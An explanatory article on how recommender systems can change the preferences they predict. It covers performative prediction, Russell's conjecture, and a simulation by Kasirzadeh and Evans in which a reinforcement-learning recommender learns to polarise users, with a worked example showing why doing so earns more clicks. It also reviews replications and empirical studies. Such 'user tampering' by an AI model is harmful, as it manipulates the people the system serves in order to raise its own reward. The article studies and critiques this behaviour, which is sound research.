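# How machine-learning systems can change the preferences and behaviour they are trained to predict

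## How a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts

A recommender system is software that chooses, from a large pool of videos, articles or products, the few that a particular person will see. Many recommenders estimate the probability that the person will click on each item, and engineers score the software by how close those estimates come to what people then do. The score can rise because the estimates fit people's habits more closely, or because the habits change and become easier to predict. Someone who opens about half of the cooking videos on their screen, in no discernible pattern, is hard to predict. If a few months of recommendations lead that person to open nearly all of them, the software will score better even though it has not become better at predicting people.

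This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the score doesn't show which of the two cases has occurred. In *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that when a system repeatedly learns from its users' behaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned something about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that serve its objective.

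### What a recommender learns from

Click predictors are usually trained by supervised learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a supervised learning algorithm receives labelled examples and produces a rule for labelling new ones. For a click predictor, each example is a person paired with an item, and the label records whether the person clicked.

Treating clicks as evidence of what people want borrows an idea from economics. When someone picks one option over another, economists infer that they prefer it and call this a revealed preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work and contrasts it with stated preference, which researchers elicit by asking. Both can mislead, because people sometimes answer dishonestly or respond to the wording of the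 question, and a choice shows only what someone took from the options available. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely dropped recommenders that use people's explicit ratings, because they predicted behaviour less well than recommenders based on behaviour. But preferences and behaviour influence each other. People often acquire a taste for something after doing it, so a log of clicks on recommended items partly reflects what the recommender showed them.

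The usual training target is engagement, meaning measured responses such as viewing time, likes and comments. Platforms treat these responses as signs of preference and also use them to sell advertising, as *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) points out. But people can engage with posts they don't want to see more of. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of hateful posts. If users comment on and share them more than other posts, training for engagement favours recommending them, regardless of whether those users would say they want more.

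A system that predicts clicks needs a way to turn its predictions into choices. The simplest is to show the item with the highest predicted chance of an immediate click. Such a system is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the immediate result. Reinforcement learning can optimise over a longer horizon. The system acts, receives some amount of reward, observes how the situation has changed, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action.

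Suppose one video has a 30 per cent chance of a click tonight and does not change the viewer. Another has only a 20 per cent chance, but showing it once raises the chance of a click to 50 per cent on every later night. Over ten nights, the first video yields 3 clicks on average and the second 4.7. A myopic recommender, which maximises only tonight's clicks, shows the first, but one trained by reinforcement learning on total clicks can learn to show the second because it changes the viewer in a way that brings more clicks later.

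### Three routes from a prediction to a change in behaviour

A prediction can change a person's behaviour when it is used to decide what they are shown or offered. A recommender influences what people come to know about and like through what it shows them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant, who may not know that a prediction was made, defaults.

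People can move towards a prediction that they see or imagine. If a film site shows viewers its guess at their rating just before asking for it, their ratings may drift towards the guess. Somebody who believes that a machine has already worked out their choice may act on that belief, even if no prediction exists. People can also move away from a forecast. Drivers who read that a road is clear may fill it, and voters who read that a candidate is losing may rally behind that candidate.

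People may also change their signals to steer the system. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of school success counts the books in a household. These people's preferences may not have changed, but their data have, and revealed preference, which takes every choice at face value, gives the wrong answer about what they want.

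In all of these cases, a company's logs show the data shifting after the model goes live, but the remedies differ. Hiding the predicted rating would help the film viewer but would not address the problem in the bank example.

### Effects, incentives and learned strategies

Discussions of recommenders often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system has an effect on people, which means only that they would have behaved differently without it. For example, a radio station that picks its songs by lottery will change some listeners' tastes. The second is that there is an incentive for the effect, which means that causing it would improve the system's measured performance, whether or not the system ever learns to cause it. The lottery has no measured performance, so it has no incentive. The third is that the system has a learned strategy, which means that training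 has produced a policy that causes the effect because doing so improves measured performance.

Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), argue that any recommender influences its users, so choosing which one to release also means choosing, knowingly or not, how to influence them. They add that training a recommender over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), coined the term "user tampering" for a learned strategy of this kind, and they report a simulated recommender that acquired one.

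A randomised comparison between people who use a system and people who do not can show that the system has an effect, but not that it follows a strategy, since the lottery station would pass the same test. Identifying an incentive requires knowing the objective and having some account of how people respond. To identify a strategy, researchers have to examine the trained policy itself, for instance by removing the reward for the behaviour from training and checking whether the behaviour goes away. A system that does not plan can still have large effects. Even a myopic system can cause a lot of auto-induced distributional shift, the term researchers use for any change in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause.

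### Performative prediction

Theories of forecasts that change what they predict are much older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), starts with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true.

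Their argument uses a curve that shows the outcome each forecast produces, where forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The curve starts on or above the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal, because a forecast of 0 cannot produce an outcome below 0. It ends on or below the diagonal, because a forecast of 1 cannot produce an outcome above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecaster who announces the value at that point will be right.

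Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction: prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. (The word comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. To say "I apologise" is to perform an apology, not to describe one.) In their notation θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's expected loss, or average error, on data from a distribution D. Ordinary training treats D as fixed. Performative risk does not:

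PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

This is the expected loss of a model on the data that the deployed model itself induces. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to make the quantity small. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ that is in use now:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the new model fits people's current behaviour, and reducing it is learning in the usual sense. The bracketed term measures how much easier or harder people become to predict once the new model replaces the old one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this second term "steering".

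There are two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data its deployment produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk once deployed. An optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's and may be much lower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the incoming data never contradict the model even though a better one may exist.

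The company can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, retraining, and seeing whether anything changes. To confirm that the model is optimal, it would have to know how people would react to every model it has not deployed. A trial on a few users is of limited help. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse what happens when people in the trial also react to predictions. In their worst case, these reactions make the predictions come true in the trial, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong. They prove limits on how large the error can then be, and find that the more a model changes a population, the less reliably anyone can learn about that population from the data.

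The basic definition of performative prediction also assumes that the same model always induces the same distribution, regardless of what people saw before. This describes taste poorly, since what people like can depend on what they have already seen. Extensions of the theory let the distribution depend on the population's current state as well as on the model.

### A worked illustration

The gap between a stable point and an optimum already appears with one person and one item. The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real platform. A model forecasts that the person will click with probability f. The forecast affects how prominently the item appears, and the person then clicks with probability

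q = 0.5 + e(f − 0.5)

where e is the strength of the influence. At e = 0 the person clicks half the time whatever the forecast, and at e = 1 every forecast comes true.

The squared error is (1 − f)² if the person clicks and f² if they don't. Its average works out at (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The second is the person's own unpredictability, which is greatest when they click half the time and vanishes when they always or never click. Substituting for q gives

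expected squared error = 0.25 + (1 − 2e)(f − 0.5)²

Now suppose e = 0.8 and the first forecast is 1. Each retraining replaces the current forecast with the click rate that forecast produced.

| Forecast in use (f) | Click probability it produces (q) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.154 |
| 0.820 | 0.756 | 0.189 |
| 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.211 |
| … | … | … |
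| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each retraining appears to improve the forecast when it is tested on the data already collected. While the forecast is 1, the person clicks 90 per cent of the time, and on those data a forecast of 0.9 would have an error of 0.09 instead of 0.10. But once the company deploys the 0.9 forecast, the click rate falls to 82 per cent and the error rises to 0.154. The process settles at a forecast of 0.5, which matches the click rate exactly, but the person's clicks are then as unpredictable as a coin toss.

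An engineer who takes the influence into account would choose a forecast of 0 or 1 and get an error of 0.10. With a forecast of 1, the true probability is 0.9, so the forecast's inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the error, but the person's unpredictability drops from 0.25 to 0.09. In terms of learning and steering, switching from 0.5 to 1 makes the forecast fit current behaviour much worse, raising the error on the old data from 0.25 to 0.50, and steering then reduces the error by 0.40.

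A developer can find the extreme without knowing the formula. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review some methods that deploy slight variants of a model and move in whatever direction lowers the error after deployment. If the forecast starts at 0.5, a variant at 0.55 scores 0.2485 and one at 0.6 scores 0.244. Small steps like these, each improving the score, lead all the way to 0 or 1.

When e is below 0.5, the best forecast in this example is the stable one, 0.5, so steering gains nothing. This threshold exists only because the person starts out perfectly undecided. If they instead have a 60 per cent chance of clicking when the forecast is 0.6, and the influence is weak (e = 0.2), the stable forecast is 0.6 but the best forecast is about 0.633, slightly closer to certainty. Moving to it reduces the error from 0.2400 to 0.2393. There is therefore an incentive to steer, but it is so small that ordinary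 noise could hide it.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a feedback rule of the same form, with predicted watch time in place of a click forecast. Average watch time is the sum of a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and a multiple β of the model's prediction, because the platform gives prominence to videos with high predictions. Earlier guarantees that retraining would settle applied only when the model's influence was small. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on the size of predictions makes retraining settle on a multiple of the stable signal however strong this reinforcing influence is, so strong feedback need not make predictions grow without limit. Even when retraining settles, though, the feedback can greatly increase how much people watch. With β = 0.8 and no penalty, predicted and actual watch time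 both settle at five times what quality alone would produce.

A platform could in principle use the same analysis to estimate the strength of its influence from three successive models. In the table above, the forecast falls by 0.10 and then by 0.08, and the ratio of the second fall to the first is 0.8, which is e. Hardt shows that the calculation fails if the audience or the strength of the influence is changing for other reasons, as is usually the case on a live platform.

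### Russell's conjecture

Russell applied this kind of reasoning to social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum question *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Content-selection algorithms typically aim to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" achieves this better than showing people what they already like. A platform can show predictable users items that they will probably click. Russell says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, and that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

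The conjecture was linked to policy proposals from the start. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, summarises an article published that August. The article argues that because feed algorithms can modify preferences, a regulator modelled on the US drug agency should organise trials of them before release. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) later used the conjecture's central claim as a premise, citing Russell's book for the idea that a recommender can do its job better if it makes its users more predictable.

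Maximising clicks and minimising prediction error are different objectives. In the illustration above, squared error is equally low at a forecast of 0, where the person clicks 10 per cent of the time, and at a forecast of 1, where they click 90 per cent of the time. Only the second case is useful to a business that earns money from clicks. Predictability helps such a business when there is also a reliable supply of items that the person will click on, and Russell's remark about extreme views is meant to connect the two. That remark is an empirical claim about people, so a simulation that assumes it cannot confirm it.

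The question on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but questions whether existing ones did. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain might be lost in noise or be trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch all its videos, so a recommender has an incentive to show it to them, but they may already have had a taste for such videos. The discussion included one piece of relevant evidence, a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. The choice of method suggests at least some short-term planning, but it remained unclear whether a myopic algorithm would have done as well.

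Russell claims that these systems change their users, that they have an incentive to do so, and that they have learned to do it as a strategy, but outsiders could not inspect how the systems worked. Experiments can test the narrower questions of whether a recommender that maximises engagement makes its users more predictable, and whether it does so because training rewarded the change.

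## A simulated news recommender that learns to polarise its users

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh tested part of Russell's conjecture by building a small simulated news platform where a recommender could win more clicks by polarising its readers. They trained the recommender by reinforcement learning and found that it repeatedly learned to polarise them. Their paper, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, also gives a causal argument that recommenders of this general design have an incentive to change their users. People cite the same study as Evans and Kasirzadeh (the 2021 preprint) or Kasirzadeh and Evans (the 2023 conference paper).

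### The user as a hidden cause

Engineers who train a recommender by reinforcement learning usually define a state, an action and a reward. The state records what the system has recently shown the user and what the user clicked. The action is the next recommendation, and the reward is typically a click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show that a user's actual interests affect what happens next, even though the state does not include them. Alice and Bob have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records for them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

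To work out what follows from this, they draw a causal influence diagram. This is a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special symbols for the decisions a system makes and for the rewards it receives. One chain of arrows in their diagram runs from the recommendation to the updated click record, and from there to the reward. Designers want the system to use this chain, because it means earning a click by picking a suitable item. A longer chain starts from the same recommendation:

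recommendation → hidden preference → later click record → later reward

What someone reads today can change what interests them tomorrow, and so change how often they click.

The method comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which defines a system as having an instrumental control incentive over a variable X when influencing X is a means to reward, not a side effect that has no bearing on it. Let U be the reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward the system would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, with everything else unchanged. The incentive exists if the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ under every optimal policy. For a recommender, the test keeps the post on the screen the same, replaces the user's opinions with those they would have formed after seeing a different post, and checks whether the chance of a click changes.

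Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. "Permits" is a weak word here. It means that the incentive exists for some of the numerical relationships that the arrows could stand for. If people with strong opinions and people with mild ones click equally often, the arrows are still there, but the system gains nothing by strengthening anyone's opinions. A diagram can therefore rule an incentive out, but it cannot show that one exists or how strong it is. (The theorem also covers only a single decision, while a recommender makes many. One way round this is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision.)

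### What counts as user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some point. This requires that recommendations can change those preferences and that some such change would raise the expected reward. Tampering can therefore be learnable even if the recommender has an incentive to tamper but has not learned a strategy for doing so.

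The definition of *exploited* tampering concerns the policy that training actually produces. Call that policy π. Now imagine a world in which recommendations have no effect on anyone's later preferences, and let π′ be the policy that the same training process would have produced there. The recommender exploits user tampering if there is at least one state s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

The comparison is necessary because a recommendation can look manipulative when it isn't. A system that shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader may just be testing what the reader likes, which would be useful even if nobody's preferences ever changed.

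Taken literally, though, the definition is very broad. A difference in behaviour in one state is enough, and two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce different behaviour in states that rarely come up. The difference also doesn't have to harm anyone. Suppose a music service spaces out a listener's favourite song because people tire of songs they hear too often. If people never tired of songs, the service would have learned to play it more. By this definition the service exploits user tampering, though few listeners would object. The definition identifies behaviour that depends on influencing people, but someone still has to judge whether the influence is acceptable.

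### Why remedies for reward tampering mostly fail here

The user could be seen as the recommender's reward function, since the user's reaction decides whether a recommendation is rewarded. Changing the user would then be a case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the standard that determines its own score. AI safety researchers had already proposed several remedies for reward tampering.

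Kasirzadeh and Evans reject this classification. The reward rule on a news platform is fixed, and a click earns one point whatever the user likes. The recommender changes how the user will respond to future items. In reinforcement learning, the transition function determines which state follows from an action, so they describe user tampering as *transition tampering*.

In a standard reward-tampering problem, the system's actions do not affect the intended standard, but the system is rewarded according to an estimate of that standard, so it can gain by corrupting the estimate. Three of the remedies that Kasirzadeh and Evans consider remove this opportunity, but they assume that the hidden standard has no causal effect on the next state the system observes, a condition called uninformativity. A recommender cannot meet this condition, because its state is a record of clicks and the user's hidden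 preferences cause those clicks. If engineers removed the clicks from the record, the system could no longer learn which recommendations succeed.

Another remedy does not need the condition. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks that occur. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user, because the change does not affect the predictions. The model has to predict what the original user would have clicked, so they suggest training it to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post on its own.

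Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who develops an interest in politics for their own reasons would keep getting very few political articles. Updating the model from recent clicks would not fully solve this, because those clicks reflect the recommender's influence as well as the person's own development. Separating the two requires an estimate of the natural preference shift, meaning how the person would have changed without the recommender. Penalties on preference shifts depend on such an estimate. Another proposal, path-specific objectives, is meant to stop a system from pursuing rewards that arrive through specified causal routes. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the recommender into parts. The part that represents the user's engagement would not use reinforcement learning, while parts that represent other interests, such as those of content creators,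 could still plan ahead.

### Three sources, five users and one rule

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on an item from each source. Five users take part in training, and they begin with these probabilities:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
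|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users in the simulation change only when they see items from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random "polarization factor" with a mean greater than 1. Right-wing users react in the same way to left-wing items. The paper does not specify the factor's distribution beyond its mean. Its main text caps the click probabilities at 0.75, so that no user ends up clicking on everything from their own side, but the formula in the appendix caps them at 1.

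Centrist items and items from the user's own side have no effect on preferences, and no click probability ever falls. The recommender can therefore influence users only by polarising them, which here means making them more likely to click on their own side's items. A polarised left-wing user is no less likely to click on right-wing items than before.

The recommender's input is six counts, which record how many items it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It is not told which user it is serving. With 30 recommendations there are just under two million possible combinations of counts, few enough to store in a table, so Kasirzadeh and Evans use tabular Q-learning. For each combination of counts and each possible next recommendation, the table holds an estimate of the total reward from that point on. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the relevant entry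 towards the reward just received plus 0.999 times the highest estimate for the new combination of counts. The factor of 0.999 discounts future rewards very slightly at each step. Once training ends, the recommender picks the option with the highest estimate.

The program can learn to change the user's opinions even though no part of it represents them. One of the six counts is the number of right-wing items shown so far. If left-wing items do better when that count is high, the program raises its entries for those states and then, step by step, for the earlier decisions that led to them.

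Platforms that use this approach generally replace the table with a neural network, which is called deep Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges to the best policy, whereas training a neural network might produce a harmless policy only because it failed to find one with a higher reward. But the guarantee requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and their example of Alice and Bob shows that a click record leaves some of this information out.

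### What the recommender learned

They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of an episode, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had. During the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the remaining half it showed mainly left-wing items, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. With right-wing users it did the reverse.

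The centrist user got mostly centrist items throughout. The polarisation rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users, so the recommender could not gain anything by trying to change this one. It had therefore learned to identify which users it could influence before showing them opposing content, rather than showing some to everyone.

The three phases also appeared with four users who were not used in training. Two had more extreme preferences than any training user, and the other two leaned left or right but had little interest in centrist items. This is only modest evidence that the result generalises, because the new users follow the same rule as the training users and produce the same kinds of click record. Retraining the recommender several times produced much the same policy each time.

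### Why it pays to show people what they dislike

An example with the strong-left user shows where the extra clicks come from. This example assumes that the polarisation factor is always 1.1, a figure chosen here for illustration, and that the recommender has already identified the user. If it shows 30 left-wing items, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. It could instead start with some right-wing items. Each has only a 0.1 chance of a click but multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by 1.1.

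| Right-wing items shown first | Left-wing click probability afterwards | Expected clicks from all 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 16.6 |
| 7 | 0.75 (at the cap) | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 (at the cap) | 16.0 |

The best number of right-wing items is seven. They bring in 0.7 clicks on average, and the remaining 23 items bring in 23 × 0.75 = 17.25. Seven left-wing items would have brought in 2.8 clicks, so the strategy starts out behind and only draws level after the thirteenth recommendation. A myopic recommender would never start it, because a right-wing item is always less likely to get the next click than a left-wing one.

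The user also becomes slightly more predictable, as Russell supposed. The variance of a single click falls from 0.24 to about 0.19, but in this simulation that is only a by-product of the higher click rate.

Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how strong the influence is and how long the episode lasts. Over 30 recommendations, showing a right-wing item is worthwhile only if it raises the left-wing click probability by at least about 2.6 per cent. Over 300 recommendations, a rise of about 0.25 per cent is enough. Real platforms make far more than 30 recommendations to a regular user, so an influence too weak to notice could still be worth exploiting, provided it lasts and the system can detect it during training.

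### A baseline that also polarises

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends sources at random for the first third of the episode and then always picks the source with the best average so far. The baseline earned a similar number of clicks. They find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though less manipulative policies could earn about as many clicks.

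However, the baseline can also polarise users, because its ten random recommendations include, on average, more than three from the opposing side. With the illustrative factor of 1.1, these would raise the strong-left user's left-wing click probability from 0.40 to about 0.55 before the baseline settled on a source. The baseline would end up with about 13 clicks, compared with 12 for a recommender that showed left-wing items from the start. The learned policy cannot reach 18, because it has to spend time identifying the user. If it divides its first seven items between left-wing and centrist content, then shows seven right-wing items and 16 left-wing ones, it gets about 14.5. The two scores may therefore be close partly because the baseline polarises people by accident and the learned policy loses clicks while profiling them.

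A better comparison would be π′, the policy from the definition of exploited tampering. Retraining the recommender with the polarisation factor fixed at 1 would produce this policy and show whether the right-wing phase disappears. Running it on users who do polarise would show how many clicks a platform loses by not exploiting them. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report this run and infer the exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. The inference is strong, since without influence the recommender would have no reason to spend a quarter of the episode on items that the user is known to dislike. The number of clicks lost by avoiding the strategy is much less certain.

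### Do opposing views polarise people?

The simulation could produce this strategy only because its users react to opposing content by clicking more on content from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that this rule is highly simplified, but they say it is based on research on social media, chiefly a field experiment on Twitter.

For that experiment, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into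 a score on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

Republicans assigned to the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative than the control group. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who correctly answered every question about the account's content, but only 53 people did so. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change. Bail and colleagues warned that the result might not hold in other settings, and they could not identify what had caused the backlash. Republicans might have been reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites.

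The simulated users are far more reactive than the people in the Twitter experiment. Both sides polarise in the simulation, but only one side did on Twitter. About 720 messages over a month, at 24 a day, had an average effect of a small fraction of one point, whereas in the worked example seven items almost double a click rate. The experiment also measured opinions, not clicks, so it does not directly support the other half of the rule, that people whose views have hardened will click more on their own side's articles.

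Most of the later experiments have not found a backlash at all. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments and saw none, even under conditions that theory says should favour it. (A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, lists eight corrections to the published article. None alters the conclusion, and the effects still run in the direction of the information that people received.)

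Survey experiments usually involve brief exposure, but Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, ran one closer to the Twitter study. Over twelve days, they asked liberals to read six political articles on sites such as *Breitbart*, and conservatives to read six on sites such as *Mother Jones*. They chose some of the most extreme outlets on each side because backlash, if it is common, should appear there. Compared with a control group, readers did not become more extreme in their positions on any of five issues, even among strong partisans. They did become slightly more hostile towards people who disagreed with them on certain issues, but these effects disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Six articles are much less exposure than 720 tweets, so this does not directly contradict the Twitter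 result.

Casas and colleagues also describe two experiments with greater exposure. In one, people made Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, which had no polarising effect. In the other, Facebook users subscribed to as many as four outlets from the opposing side and became less hostile towards the other party, but their policy views stayed the same. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the type of source may explain part of the disagreement with Bail and colleagues, because the Facebook experiment used news outlets and the Twitter experiment relied heavily on opinion leaders.

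In a study published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. The viewers learned from it and their attitudes became more moderate, according to a summary of the study, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that the viewers came to like Donald Trump less and to support voting by mail more, but did not change their party or their views on race, climate change or policing.

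Backlash may still occur among some people with some sources, as it seems to have among the Republicans on Twitter, but it doesn't seem to be how partisans generally respond to the other side. If opposing articles usually leave people's opinions unchanged or moderate them slightly, a recommender that copied the simulated strategy would lose clicks during the second phase and not regain them in the third.

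The evidence above counts against one mechanism, the only one available to this recommender, but social media may still increase polarisation in other ways. The same systematic review found that most studies associate heavy use of digital media with greater polarisation, and the causal studies it covers largely agree.

### Other algorithms and other simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans called for replications with deep Q-learning and more realistic users. Sparr (2022) tried both in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by their preprint. Each simulated user has a political position between −1 and 1, and the recommender chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Items fairly close to a user's position persuade the user to move towards them, while very distant items cause a backlash that pushes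 the user away. Users who see too many items they don't want may leave the platform.

Sparr trained one deep Q-learning agent with a reward for every click and a penalty whenever a user left. The agent shifted users' beliefs only a little. It sorted users into a left-wing and a right-wing cluster, which slightly increased the average distance between their beliefs, but it recommended almost no far-left or far-right content and ended up with fewer extreme users. Users clicked on 60 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for a hand-written program that sampled each user's tastes and then kept showing the most successful category.

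Another agent received a reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right items, and it did polarise users. It first showed moderate users content near their own views, which made them more engaged and so, in this simulation, easier to influence. It then showed them extreme content. Most users finished near one end of the scale, though about half of those who started in the centre quit the platform.

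Deep Q-learning can evidently learn to shift people's opinions over many steps, so a weak algorithm is unlikely to be why the click-only agent failed to polarise users. A better explanation is that polarising them would not have increased clicks. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends only on the distance between the item and the user's position, so an extremist who sees extreme content clicks as often as a moderate who sees moderate content. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarising the strong-left user can raise the click rate from 0.40 to 0.75, and the agent learned to do so. Carroll and colleagues, who trained reinforcement-learning recommenders on more elaborate simulated users, also deliberately built in an incentive to shift users, by making choices less random in some regions of taste than in others.

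The empirical question is therefore whether more polarised people click more, and there is little direct evidence on it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a field experiment on X, found that changing how much hostile partisan content people saw altered their feelings towards the other party but had no significant effect on how often they reposted or favourited posts. This gives no sign of a large gain in engagement from polarising users, but it isn't conclusive, because the experiment changed the feed as well as the people reading it.

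Simulations can also produce polarisation without any backlash. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models a recommender that shows people content matching their current opinions, and this content pushes them towards the extremes. In simulations with 100 users over 30 steps, more varied recommendations reduced both polarisation and engagement. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates the users with language models that write to one another, instead of with equations. Opinions were more spread out with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 on the study's measure, although none of the recommenders was learning to maximise a reward.

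If people become more extreme by reading what they already agree with, a recommender can polarise them without planning ahead. The item they are most likely to click now is also the one that changes their opinions, and a myopic recommender will show it for the click alone. It would show the same item if opinions could not change, so it does not meet the definition of exploited user tampering, however extreme its users become.

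## Predictors that change their audience without being told to plan ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender to collect clicks over many steps, as did Sparr, so the training rewarded planning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that a system can come to exploit its influence on its users even if it learns only to predict the next click or collect the next reward, and so gets no credit in training for later effects. This can happen when an outer process repeatedly compares several copies of the system and keeps the best, even if the objective that the copies learn from stays the same.

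### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

Auto-induced distributional shift is the change that a system's outputs cause in its own inputs. Other shifts would happen without the system, as when a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used in winter snow. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake, by contrast, changes its own data, which is its purpose. Most deployed models face both kinds of shift at once, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) puts them into a single framework.

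A recommender can change its own data in two ways. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and its click predictions will become more accurate if the remaining readers are easier to predict. Concept shift is a change in what a given user wants. People who have seen a false story before tend to find it more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and they may then click on more stories like it.

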